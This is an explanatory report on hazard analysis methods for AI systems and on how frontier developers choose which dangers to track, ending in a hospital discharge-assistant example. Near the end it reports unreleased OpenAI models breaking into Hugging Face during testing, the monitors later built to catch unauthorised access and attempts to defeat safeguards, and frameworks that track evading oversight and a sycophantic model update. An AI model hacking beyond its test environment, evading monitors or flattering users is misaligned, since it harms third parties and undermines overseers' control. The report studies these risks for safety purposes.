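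The list is also reliable only if the barriers around the model hold. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes unintended access points among a system's affordances, and those do not appear in an installer's records. A model as good at exploiting software as Claude Mythos Preview might reach the door locks through a flaw in the building's network. Analysts therefore still need to test some capabilities, particularly hacking, to judge whether the model could give itself affordances that nobody granted.

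### Trying the method on AI systems

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who assess the ethical and social risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). FMEA is an older method that starts from a list of functions or process steps. A team imagines how each could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a priority number.

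The participants welcomed the structure of both methods. Some liked that STPA begins with people and what they stand to lose. One researcher pointed out that FMEA's first step is a problem for a large model because the model's functions are spread throughout its internal representation, without clear boundaries. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a system with no defined application, or with many, such as a large language model.

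The participants gave only first impressions of the methods. They had no expertise in safety engineering, and the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it. The interviews are better evidence about the companies than about the methods. Participants said that product teams were rewarded for launching products rather than delaying them, and that ethics reviews were sometimes optional.

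Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later carried out STPA on three real systems:

| System | Type of AI | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
| Automatic insulin dosing, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards | Generative model | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

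They found that the four steps applied to all three systems with some changes, which they published as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One change lets the same component have different roles in different diagrams, because who is in control can vary. The sepsis warning is nominally advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software is controlling the doctors. Its control category under the military standard would then also change, from informing a decision to something closer to making it.

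PHASE also includes the people who build and use a model in its analysis. Developers can choose the training data and settings, but they have little control over what the model learns from them. Many of the unsafe actions in the case studies were therefore human ones. For example, a developer might set a safety filter's threshold so that harmful pictures get through, or receive incomplete safety requirements from another team. The guideline adds that a system's abilities may change after release faster than its safeguards do, a cause that engineers rarely have to consider for conventional machines.

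The storyboard case is the closest of the three to general-purpose AI. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse because it was unclear which hazards could be controlled within it. They narrowed the analysis to producing and publishing one kind of output, where the artist's prompt, the filters and the decision to publish could each prevent harm. In effect, they had to choose a use first, as in use-case enumeration.

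The researchers who developed PHASE carried out the analyses themselves and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. The case studies show that a careful team can apply STPA to very different AI systems. Testing whether STPA finds more hazards than another method would require separate teams to apply the two methods to the same system.

### Estimating how likely a harm is

STPA identifies unsafe actions without estimating their probability. Wisakanto and colleagues add estimates by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to calculate the chance of a sequence of events that damages a reactor's core.

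The assessors examine four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the parts of society it affects. They imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and look for harms that become possible. They consider harm from what the system does well and from its mistakes. They also look for combinations, such as a system that plans skilfully but misunderstands the side effects of its plans.

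The assessors then trace the steps between the system and the harm, working forwards from an aspect or backwards from an injury. For the care home, one pathway runs from the agent's control of the dampers to a resident made ill by paint fumes. Suppose decorators use strong solvents on ten days a year, the agent closes the dampers on one in 50 of those days, and staff notice too late on one in ten of those occasions. The expected number of harmful exposures per year is

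10 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.02

or one in 50 years. All three inputs are guesses, however. If each were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would change by a factor of 27, to somewhere between one exposure in two years and one in 1,350.

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid false precision by using broad bands for likelihood and six levels of severity. Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions at each step. When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable figure.

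Wisakanto and colleagues face the same shortage of data that led the US Department of Defense to reject failure probabilities for software, and they use structured judgement to make up for it. Some practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed would be sceptical. One said that for some future risks you can't tell whether they are 10% or 90% likely. With that much uncertainty, the final number is of little use, but the calculation still shows what to measure. The care home, for example, could easily count how often the agent closes the dampers during the day.

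The method was designed to cover many pathways to harm roughly instead of a few in detail, since nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. The workbook was published as an early version in initial user testing, so its usefulness had yet to be demonstrated.

### Robots that take open-ended instructions

A household robot that follows ordinary language has many of the same problems as a chatbot, but it can also act physically on its surroundings. Sinha and colleagues write that engineers can define some physical limits precisely, such as how hard a robot may press against a person. They consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules, such as not handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a heater. Someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, without having to say so.

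Conventional hazard analysis for robots begins with a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, replace that list with the attributes of the people, objects and tasks in an instruction. Suppose someone tells a robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing nearby:

1. A program picks out the important elements, such as "child" and "delivery".
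2. It looks up their attributes in a set of rules written by experts. A child may move sideways suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay steady.
3. A language model works out how the attributes could combine to cause harm. Here, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills over the child.
4. The model receives the robot's specifications and relevant safety standards, and writes a requirement. When the robot carries something hot and might hit someone, it must limit how sharply it brakes.

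An analyst who analyzed "navigate" and "carry" separately could easily miss this hazard, because stopping for a child is normally the safe thing to do. The system, ARGOS, checks combinations of up to three factors. Ten factors would give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which would be tedious to check by hand but manageable for a program.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared ARGOS with a plain request to the same language model and with a prompt that led the model through the physics step by step. A second language model and three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios out of 10:

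| Quality and judge | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds rare or hidden risks, according to the model | 6.24 | 6.66 | 8.56 |
| Finds rare or hidden risks, according to people | 6.43 | 5.29 | 7.26 |
| Physically realistic, according to the model | 8.88 | 8.84 | 9.46 |
| Physically realistic, according to people | 6.97 | 7.34 | 7.94 |

ARGOS ranked first with both the human reviewers and the language model that served as a judge, but the two scored the step-by-step prompt differently. The reviewers gave its output low marks for repetition. In one case it described the risk of slipping six times in different words. The model apparently penalized the repetition less, so a team that used only a language model to assess its hazard list could mistake a long list for a thorough one.

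The attributes seem to have mattered more than the safety standards. In a separate test of the written requirements, the average score was 7.38 with neither, 7.28 with the standards alone, 7.85 with the attributes alone and 7.97 with both. The scores varied widely, so the smallest differences may mean little.

ARGOS needs a list of attributes instead of a list of functions. This helps if the same attributes recur in many tasks, as heat and sharpness do, but the program can't look up an attribute that the experts left out. The scores also measure the quality of the hazards that ARGOS found, so the average can be high even if ARGOS missed many others.

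### How complete is a list of hazards?

An analyst can complete an STPA table and still miss a fatal hazard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that nobody can verify, before a system is in use, that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Experts also divide up the same system differently. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees (diagrams of how events combine to cause an accident).

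One partial check is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all the hazards there are. That gives an estimated total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two teams named 50 different hazards between them, so about ten may be missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

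Even counting the overlap takes judgement, because two analysts may describe the same hazard in different words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared the work of several language models, their original program reported complete disagreement only because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version matched entries by shared words, but it still understated agreement on most kinds of entry by 43 to 61 percentage points relative to matching by meaning.

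Teams whose members have similar backgrounds are also likely to share blind spots. Siddique illustrates this with a formula for three people and an AI system who work separately and then combine their results. With Siddique's assumed values, they find 88% of the safety problems, and almost all of the missing 12% comes from shared blind spots. Adding a fourth similar analyst would make almost no difference. One of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 said that a major difficulty in assessing risk was who was in the room. For the care home, inviting the caretaker and a resident's daughter would probably be more useful than inviting another engineer.

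The usual objection to starting from losses is that analysts can only prevent the ones they imagine. PHASE deals with this partly by having analysts draw on published lists of harms, regulations and the people affected. For example, the storyboard analysis included the loss of creativity and diversity, which a traditional safety engineer would probably have left out. The objection applies equally to functional hazard analysis, where analysts have to imagine the consequences of each failure.

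The methods also have different gaps. In the care home's diagram, the model is a single box, and STPA gives little insight into what might go wrong inside it. *HySAFE-AI*, by Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia (2025), tries to fill that gap for self-driving cars by adding AI-specific failures to FMEA. One example is an image model that detects a nonexistent pedestrian after engineers compress the model to fit the car's computer. The paper scores this failure 9 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to give a priority of 252.

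Pitale and colleagues' approach requires detailed knowledge of the model's architecture, which a care home that rents a model from another company won't have. Multiplying the scores can also rank severe failures lower. Pitale and colleagues gave physically impossible manoeuvres the maximum severity of 10, but a priority of only 150 because they judged them less likely. A functional hazard analysis would have ranked the most severe consequence first.

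### Public chatbots and long analyses

The control structure is less clear for a chatbot open to everyone than for the care home, where the manager, agent and caretaker have fairly clear roles. Users control the chatbot through their prompts, its answers influence what they do next, and the provider rarely knows who they are. An ethicist in the 2022 interviews warned that any diagram of a control structure replaces social life with crude substitutes.

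Analysts can still draw the part that the provider controls. The provider decides when to release an update, what standing instructions to give the model, where to set its filters and which permissions to grant. If xAI had applied the third step to the action "post an edited picture publicly", the analysts would have had to identify when posting would be unsafe, for example when the person pictured has not agreed. For OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the action would have been "release the update", and one unsafe situation would have been releasing it while expert testers had unresolved concerns.

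Both answers are easier to see in hindsight, but neither required a list of everything people do with chatbots, and both would have pointed to a decision that somebody at the company could change. For a public chatbot, STPA is better at examining the provider's decisions than at finding the uses that matter for safety. It helps less once the chatbot's answer reaches the user, because the provider's diagram would look the same whether a student or a pharmacist had asked about a dose of morphine.

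The work is also slow. The insulin study took eight months of meetings about one device, which helps explain why Tetteh and colleagues describe cost as the main limit on STPA's adoption. A product manager in the 2022 interviews thought companies would have to hire an entirely new kind of person. Rismani and colleagues point out that when makers of cars and medical devices adopted safety engineering, regulations and organisations changed too. A full analysis is easier to justify for an agent that controls a building than for one that drafts letters, so a company could reserve it for models with permission to do something dangerous.

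### Do language models help the analysts?

Language models can do much of the repetitive work. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. A language model then has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. In tests with models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

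This guarantees that nobody skips a row, but only for actions already on the diagram. The model drafts the losses, the hazards and the diagram without any such check. If it leaves the dampers off the diagram, the tool will not create a blank entry for closing them.

Siddique summarises several earlier studies of the quality of such drafts. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 wrote for an STPA. In another, which tested four models on a method from the chemical industry, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Today's models are much stronger, so these error rates are probably out of date. They also cover only mistakes in the draft, which a reviewer can see, and leave out hazards that the reviewer failed to think of after reading it.

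Siddique is more worried about those omissions. An engineer who starts from a model's draft may adopt its categories, spend most of the available time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard that the model didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. Let *m* be the share of safety problems that the model finds and *h* the share that an engineer would find alone. If a reviewer keeps only a fraction *a* of that ability after reading the draft, and a fraction *t* after the cut in time, the pair will find

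*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* × *t* × *h*

Siddique assumes that *m* is 0.65, *h* is 0.85, *a* is 0.168 and *t* is 0.6. The result is 68%, well below the 85% that the engineer would have found without help. Siddique compares this with other ways of dividing the work:

| Who does what | Share of problems found |
|---|---|
| One engineer works alone | 85% |
| The model writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
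| An engineer does the analysis and the model formats it | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| An engineer writes a list and the model looks for gaps | 90% |

The table illustrates Siddique's argument with plausible values, not measured ones. The comparison is uneven because only the second row includes the 40% cut in time. With the same cut, the engineer who writes the first list would find 51% alone and about 67% with the model's help, slightly less than in the arrangement that Siddique warns against. The order of work therefore matters only if managers leave people enough time to think.

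The formula can also show what share of problems a model must find before its drafts do no harm. Siddique puts this threshold at 74%, but the formula and the assumed values produce about 84%. Today's best models may exceed either figure on some systems, though nobody can confirm that without a complete list of those systems' problems.

The experimental evidence is indirect and mixed. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But users of Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms, became better at identifying harms on their own, perhaps partly because it gave them suggestions to edit rather than a finished analysis to approve. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse systems under each arrangement.

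Until someone runs those studies, writing a first list by hand before seeing the model's draft is an easy precaution. The care home's caretaker could do it in an afternoon and would probably remember that the decorators are coming in March.

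## Which functions developers and regulators have chosen to track

Developers of the most capable models have chosen which dangers to test for without waiting for a complete list of hazards. Many publish their choices in a safety framework, a document that also sets out what the company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

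A company may act on more than it has promised to look for in its framework. For example, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to.

### What four companies track

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise it. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

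| Company and version | What it tracks | Starting point | Who decides | Added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Capability | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group and with oversight by a board committee | Made self-improvement a separate category; moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research list; dropped persuasion |
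| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophic risks, which it describes in risk reports | Capability levels in the first version; risk reports now | Anthropic, with external review of risk reports | Added risk reports and a safety roadmap in version 3 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Capability | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Added manipulation in 2025 and levels for less severe harm in 2026 |
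| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks; loss of control | Outcome | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Added loss of control; named nuclear and radiological risks and control of physical machines as emerging areas |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all track abilities related to weapons and hacking, but they categorize other abilities differently. OpenAI has a separate category for the ability to do AI research, while Meta treats that ability as one of several ways a company could become unable to check its models before release.

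None of these three companies starts from a list of what people use its models for. Meta records a model's intended uses during planning, but it chooses its tests based on the catastrophes it wants to prevent.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed list. Its first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Notes on those levels are now in an appendix, and the main text covers recommendations for the whole industry, the roadmap and the risk reports. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow, but adds that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out. A risk report can address a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but a fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to check.

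### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
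4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

The third criterion sets a very high threshold for harm. In the US military standard, a single death or a loss of $10 million is enough for the top severity class. OpenAI's financial limit is more than 10,000 times that amount.

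OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability that qualifies. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place during development. OpenAI may list capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm as Research Categories, for which it works on better tests.

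OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it removed the category. It gave two main reasons: the risks did not fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm, and many of them needed solutions at the level of society. It continued to forbid political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations. OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one, but they can be applied both to persuasion and to emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot:

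| Criterion | Persuasion | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably: a campaign run by a model could incite violence | Probably: a dependent user could follow dangerous advice |
| Measurable | Partly: trials can detect changed opinions, but not the violence that might follow | Partly: testers can score a model's answers, but not what later happens to users |
| Severe | Doubtful, and OpenAI's main objection | Doubtful, unless thousands of separate cases count together |
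| Net new | Probably: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new | Probably, for the same reason |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly no: opinions change slowly and opponents can reply, though an election is hard to rerun | Mostly no: attachment grows slowly and the company can change the model, though a death is final |

Whether emotional attachment to ChatGPT meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm depends on how deaths are counted. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2025. If that attachment contributed to the death of one in 500 of them, a rate chosen only for illustration, 2,400 people would die. That total would reach the "thousands" in the definition, but each death would be a separate event, and the definition does not make clear whether such deaths are added together.

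The fifth criterion would probably exclude both functions even if the numbers were larger. There is a good argument for this criterion, since OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but nobody can recall a pathogen. However, a company can correct a gradual harm only if it notices the harm, so leaving such harms off the list makes sense only if somebody else is watching for them.

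OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists the tests for emotional reliance that the company added to its baseline safety evaluations in October 2025. A function can therefore have a standard test without being a tracked category, as emotional reliance does. OpenAI did not even make persuasion a Research Category, although it said it would keep studying it.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

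Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a narrower category, "harmful manipulation". It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in specific high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), so it would exclude a chatbot that persuades a shopper to switch coffee brands.

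Google DeepMind calls the new level exploratory and accepts that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, these are reasons to leave manipulation off the list. Google DeepMind uses them at a later stage, to argue against security measures that would seriously slow innovation. The two companies seem to disagree more about when to consider how slowly the harm would occur than about the danger itself. Google DeepMind's order is closer to functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list a function before deciding how much work to do on it.

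Google DeepMind (2026) has also shown that part of the danger of manipulation can be measured. In its experiments, researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to have no AI, to talk to a model without explicit instructions to steer them, or to talk to a model with such instructions. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes and behaviour again. They assessed both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model tries it).

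These experiments weaken the argument for leaving manipulation out on the grounds that nobody can test for it. Justifying a threshold would still mean showing how a change of mind in one conversation could add up to harm on the severe scale that Google DeepMind's level requires.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. They cover weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to evade oversight, but not yet manipulation. The new levels are a step towards the graded classes of the military standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that this was the company's only update to the framework without a press release.

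### From a scam to a test at Meta

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes because it expects them to change less than the abilities of any particular model. It then works back to the model, as analysts do in STPA, although it ends with tests of abilities and tendencies, not with a table of control actions. One of its outcomes is mass fraud:

1. **Outcome.** Long-running fraud, extortion and scams cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
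2. **Threat scenario.** Criminals automate the work of choosing victims, gaining their trust, avoiding detection and moving the money, at much lower cost than they could without advanced AI. One example is "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends someone over weeks before suggesting a fake investment.
3. **Enabling capabilities.** The model can run tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once, or move money through chains of accounts while avoiding controls on money laundering.
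4. **Bottlenecks.** Experts study today's scams to find the steps that limit criminals most, and design a test for each step that AI could plausibly make easier.
5. **Threshold.** Meta sets the score at which the model counts as high-risk for a particular kind of release. It then releases the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Suppose one fraudster can keep up 20 convincing friendships, so a gang needs 50 people to groom 1,000 victims. The useful test is then whether a model can sustain many long, believable conversations, since a quiz about fraud would reveal very little. Meta has no category for persuasion, but this scenario still leads to a test of persuasion in a setting where it would cost people money.

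The scenario also counts an ordinary harm as catastrophic when it affects enough people. If 100,000 people lose $10,000 each, the total is $1 billion. Meta doesn't give a figure for a "significant" loss, so outsiders can't tell whether that would qualify.

Meta tracks an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's criteria are nearly the same, and OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on an earlier version of Meta's. Meta does not list measurability as a separate criterion, as OpenAI does, but covers it under plausibility by requiring a scenario that testers can simulate.

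In April 2026 Meta also changed its main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models are likely to meet the new standard. But at the highest level, Meta's policy is now to continue development with safeguards rather than stop it. Meta could therefore rate more models as dangerous without being more cautious.

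### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, providers consider a fixed list of risks and search for others.

The fixed list has four entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A provider that signs the chapter has to assess all four, even if it would not select them all under its own criteria.

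The provider starts its search from broad kinds of harm. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, defines systemic risks as those that a developer could reasonably expect to cause large-scale damage to people's health, safety or rights, or to society as a whole. METR said an earlier version drew mainly on the third draft of the Code, did not represent METR's ideal framework and had not been legally reviewed.

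The provider then looks for sources of risk in the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A provider that looked only at the hospital chatbot's capabilities could miss its tendency to agree with a mistaken doctor and any permission it has to set the syringe pump. These are the more likely causes of an overdose.

One hospital's dose checker would still be too small to count as a systemic risk. A general tendency to accept wrong doses might count as a risk to public health if hundreds of millions of people used the model. Emotional reliance could qualify in the same way, even if it were gradual and reversible.

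So far, the search has had little visible effect on OpenAI's list. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, names only the four specified risks. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them, but the framework doesn't describe any.

The fixed list had a modest effect. Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI was again assessing a closely related risk, manipulation. But it sets out no tiers of risk for manipulation, an area it calls exploratory, while it sets out three for each of the other areas. It believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

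OpenAI's argument about influence operations is reasonable, because each message in a campaign may look harmless. Anthropic's Clio found a spam network only by comparing many accounts, and a test of single answers would probably have missed it. But monitoring can begin only after people have access to the model. Regulators got OpenAI to add manipulation to its list, but OpenAI still has not published a score at which it would hold a model back.

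The company also now uses two definitions of severe harm. Its governance framework includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The same model could therefore pose a severe risk under one document but not the other.

### How systematic are the choices?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 2025 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. All have similar parts, starting with thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and it describes most such risk management as voluntary.

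The companies read one another's documents, so their twelve similar lists are not independent findings. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria and credits METR with the original idea of a scaling policy, and Google DeepMind refers readers to the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of how many hazards they have all missed.

The selection methods also leave much to judgement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe their assessments as partly holistic or subjective. Meta runs workshops with experts but admits it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. There is also no shared rule for what counts as a hazard, which safety engineers at York complained about in response to proposals for safety cases.

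*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Protection against such a model therefore depended heavily on where OpenAI set the cybersecurity threshold. The review also noted that the framework included almost no information about the tests themselves.

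Part of this concern proved justified in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring them at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI had hacking on its tracked list, but it had put two related abilities, acting for long periods without direction and undermining safeguards, on its research list. The break-in combined hacking with autonomous action, and it happened before any release. Tracking capabilities separately gives little warning of such combinations, especially when the company's own test supplies the tools and the network.

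OpenAI has since concluded that it needs to go beyond the framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

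This short list of unsafe actions applies whatever task the model has been given, so OpenAI has moved some way from a capability list towards a hazard-driven one. Monitoring still starts only when a model reaches a capability threshold, so a model whose capabilities the company underestimates could again go unmonitored.

### Catastrophes and ordinary harms

Critics object that such lists leave out most of the harm people experience. These companies do not track the checking of drug doses as a separate category, although a wrong answer could kill a patient. They also do not separately track legal advice, financial advice to pensioners, or photo editing, which caused a lot of trouble at X.

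The second objection is that companies choose what they can measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta has a scenario in which a model directs swarms of drones to injure people, but leaves it out of its main list because the tests are immature. The difficulty of measuring a danger is not evidence that it is small. In the nuclear case, both companies also give the better reason that weapons material is very hard to obtain.

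Measurability is a poor condition for listing a danger at all, but it is easier to defend as a condition for setting a threshold. If no test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold will never delay a release, and a company that announces one has promised very little. A research category allows a company to list a danger while somebody works on a test, provided that the company reports progress and eventually either promotes the danger or explains why not.

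Developers reply that testing effort is scarce and should go to the worst outcomes first. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. Meta says that gradual or partly repairable harms are still serious but belong to other processes.

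The argument from size is weaker than it looks if size means the expected number of deaths. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

Now suppose a billion people use the model, and bad advice kills one in ten million of them each year:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

Both figures are invented, but they show that an ordinary harm can match a catastrophe when enough people use the product. The stronger argument for putting catastrophes first is that nobody can learn from them in time. A company that discovers 20 deaths from bad medical advice can change the model before there are 100, but changing the model won't stop an epidemic that has already started.

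That argument works only if the company discovers the 20 deaths, so the dispute is largely about whether the "other policies" work. OpenAI's record is mixed. It already had written guidelines against sycophancy, but it promised to test for it before release only after the harm had occurred.

Developers could make their reply much easier to check. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it named the policies and investigations that would cover it instead, which is more than most companies offer. It could also have named the person responsible, the test that person would run, and the result that would delay a model's release. Dose checking needs the same three details, and hospitals currently have to ask developers whether they have them.

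## The three approaches applied to one system

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The contract says it will draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The assistant reads the patient's record to write them. It can also propose medication orders, which wait in a queue until a doctor signs them. Staff use the assistant through a text box in the records software, so they can ask it anything.

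The hospital is invented, but the product is realistic. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a tool that wrote discharge letters inside the records system of a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025.

### Three lists of functions

Three teams each list the assistant's functions without seeing the others' work. The first team tests capabilities by giving the model old patient records to summarise, prescriptions with planted errors and descriptions of emergency patients. It also has a second model invent more tasks. The second team lists uses by reading the contract and asking a dozen doctors, nurses and pharmacists on the wards what they would do with the text box, including things the hospital forbids. The third team starts from harms, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, and examines each action the assistant can take that could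 lead to them.

This table shows part of what they might find:

| Function | Capability testing | List of uses | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a hospital stay | Found | Found | Found |
| Check a drug dose | Found | Found | Found |
| Propose a medication order | Missed: testers had no connection to the ordering system | Found | Found |
| Advise which emergency patient to see first | Found | Missed: the team asked only ward staff | Missed: the team treated all replies as one action |
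| Write a spreadsheet formula for infusion rates | Found | Missed: nobody suggested it | Missed: the spreadsheet was not on the diagram |
| Translate a consent form | Missed: testers noted "translates well" but had no form or patient in mind | Found | Missed: the diagram began after the patient had consented |
| Tell the family doctor which test results are still due | Missed: testers checked only what the summaries stated | Missed: staff thought of it as part of summarising | Found |
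| Signal that a patient is ready to go home | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three teams missed the last function because nobody would ask the assistant to perform it. The assistant starts a draft when a patient's test results return to normal. A bed manager notices this and begins using the drafts to predict which beds will be free. Ward staff then feel pressure to send those patients home, although no doctor has decided they are well enough.

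Only the hazard team identified reporting results that are still due as a function, and it deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. The Dutch study compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a physician and the other by a language model. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the two about equally correct, but found the model's less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They rejected nine of the model's summaries, or 3.1%. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day would get about three unacceptable drafts among them.

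Newer models have shown the same weakness in a related task. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 left out an average of 1.45 items per record, a DeepSeek model 1.62, and physicians 0.68. The models invented facts no more often than the physicians did. A tester who only checks whether each sentence in a draft is true would therefore miss the most common kind of error. The hazard team is more likely to catch it because it also asks what happens if the assistant fails to provide something.

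### Rating three of the functions

The hospital can now rate each function with the military standard's severity classes and control categories. All three functions below get a criticality index of 2, for different reasons:

| Function | Worst failure | Severity | Checks before harm | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
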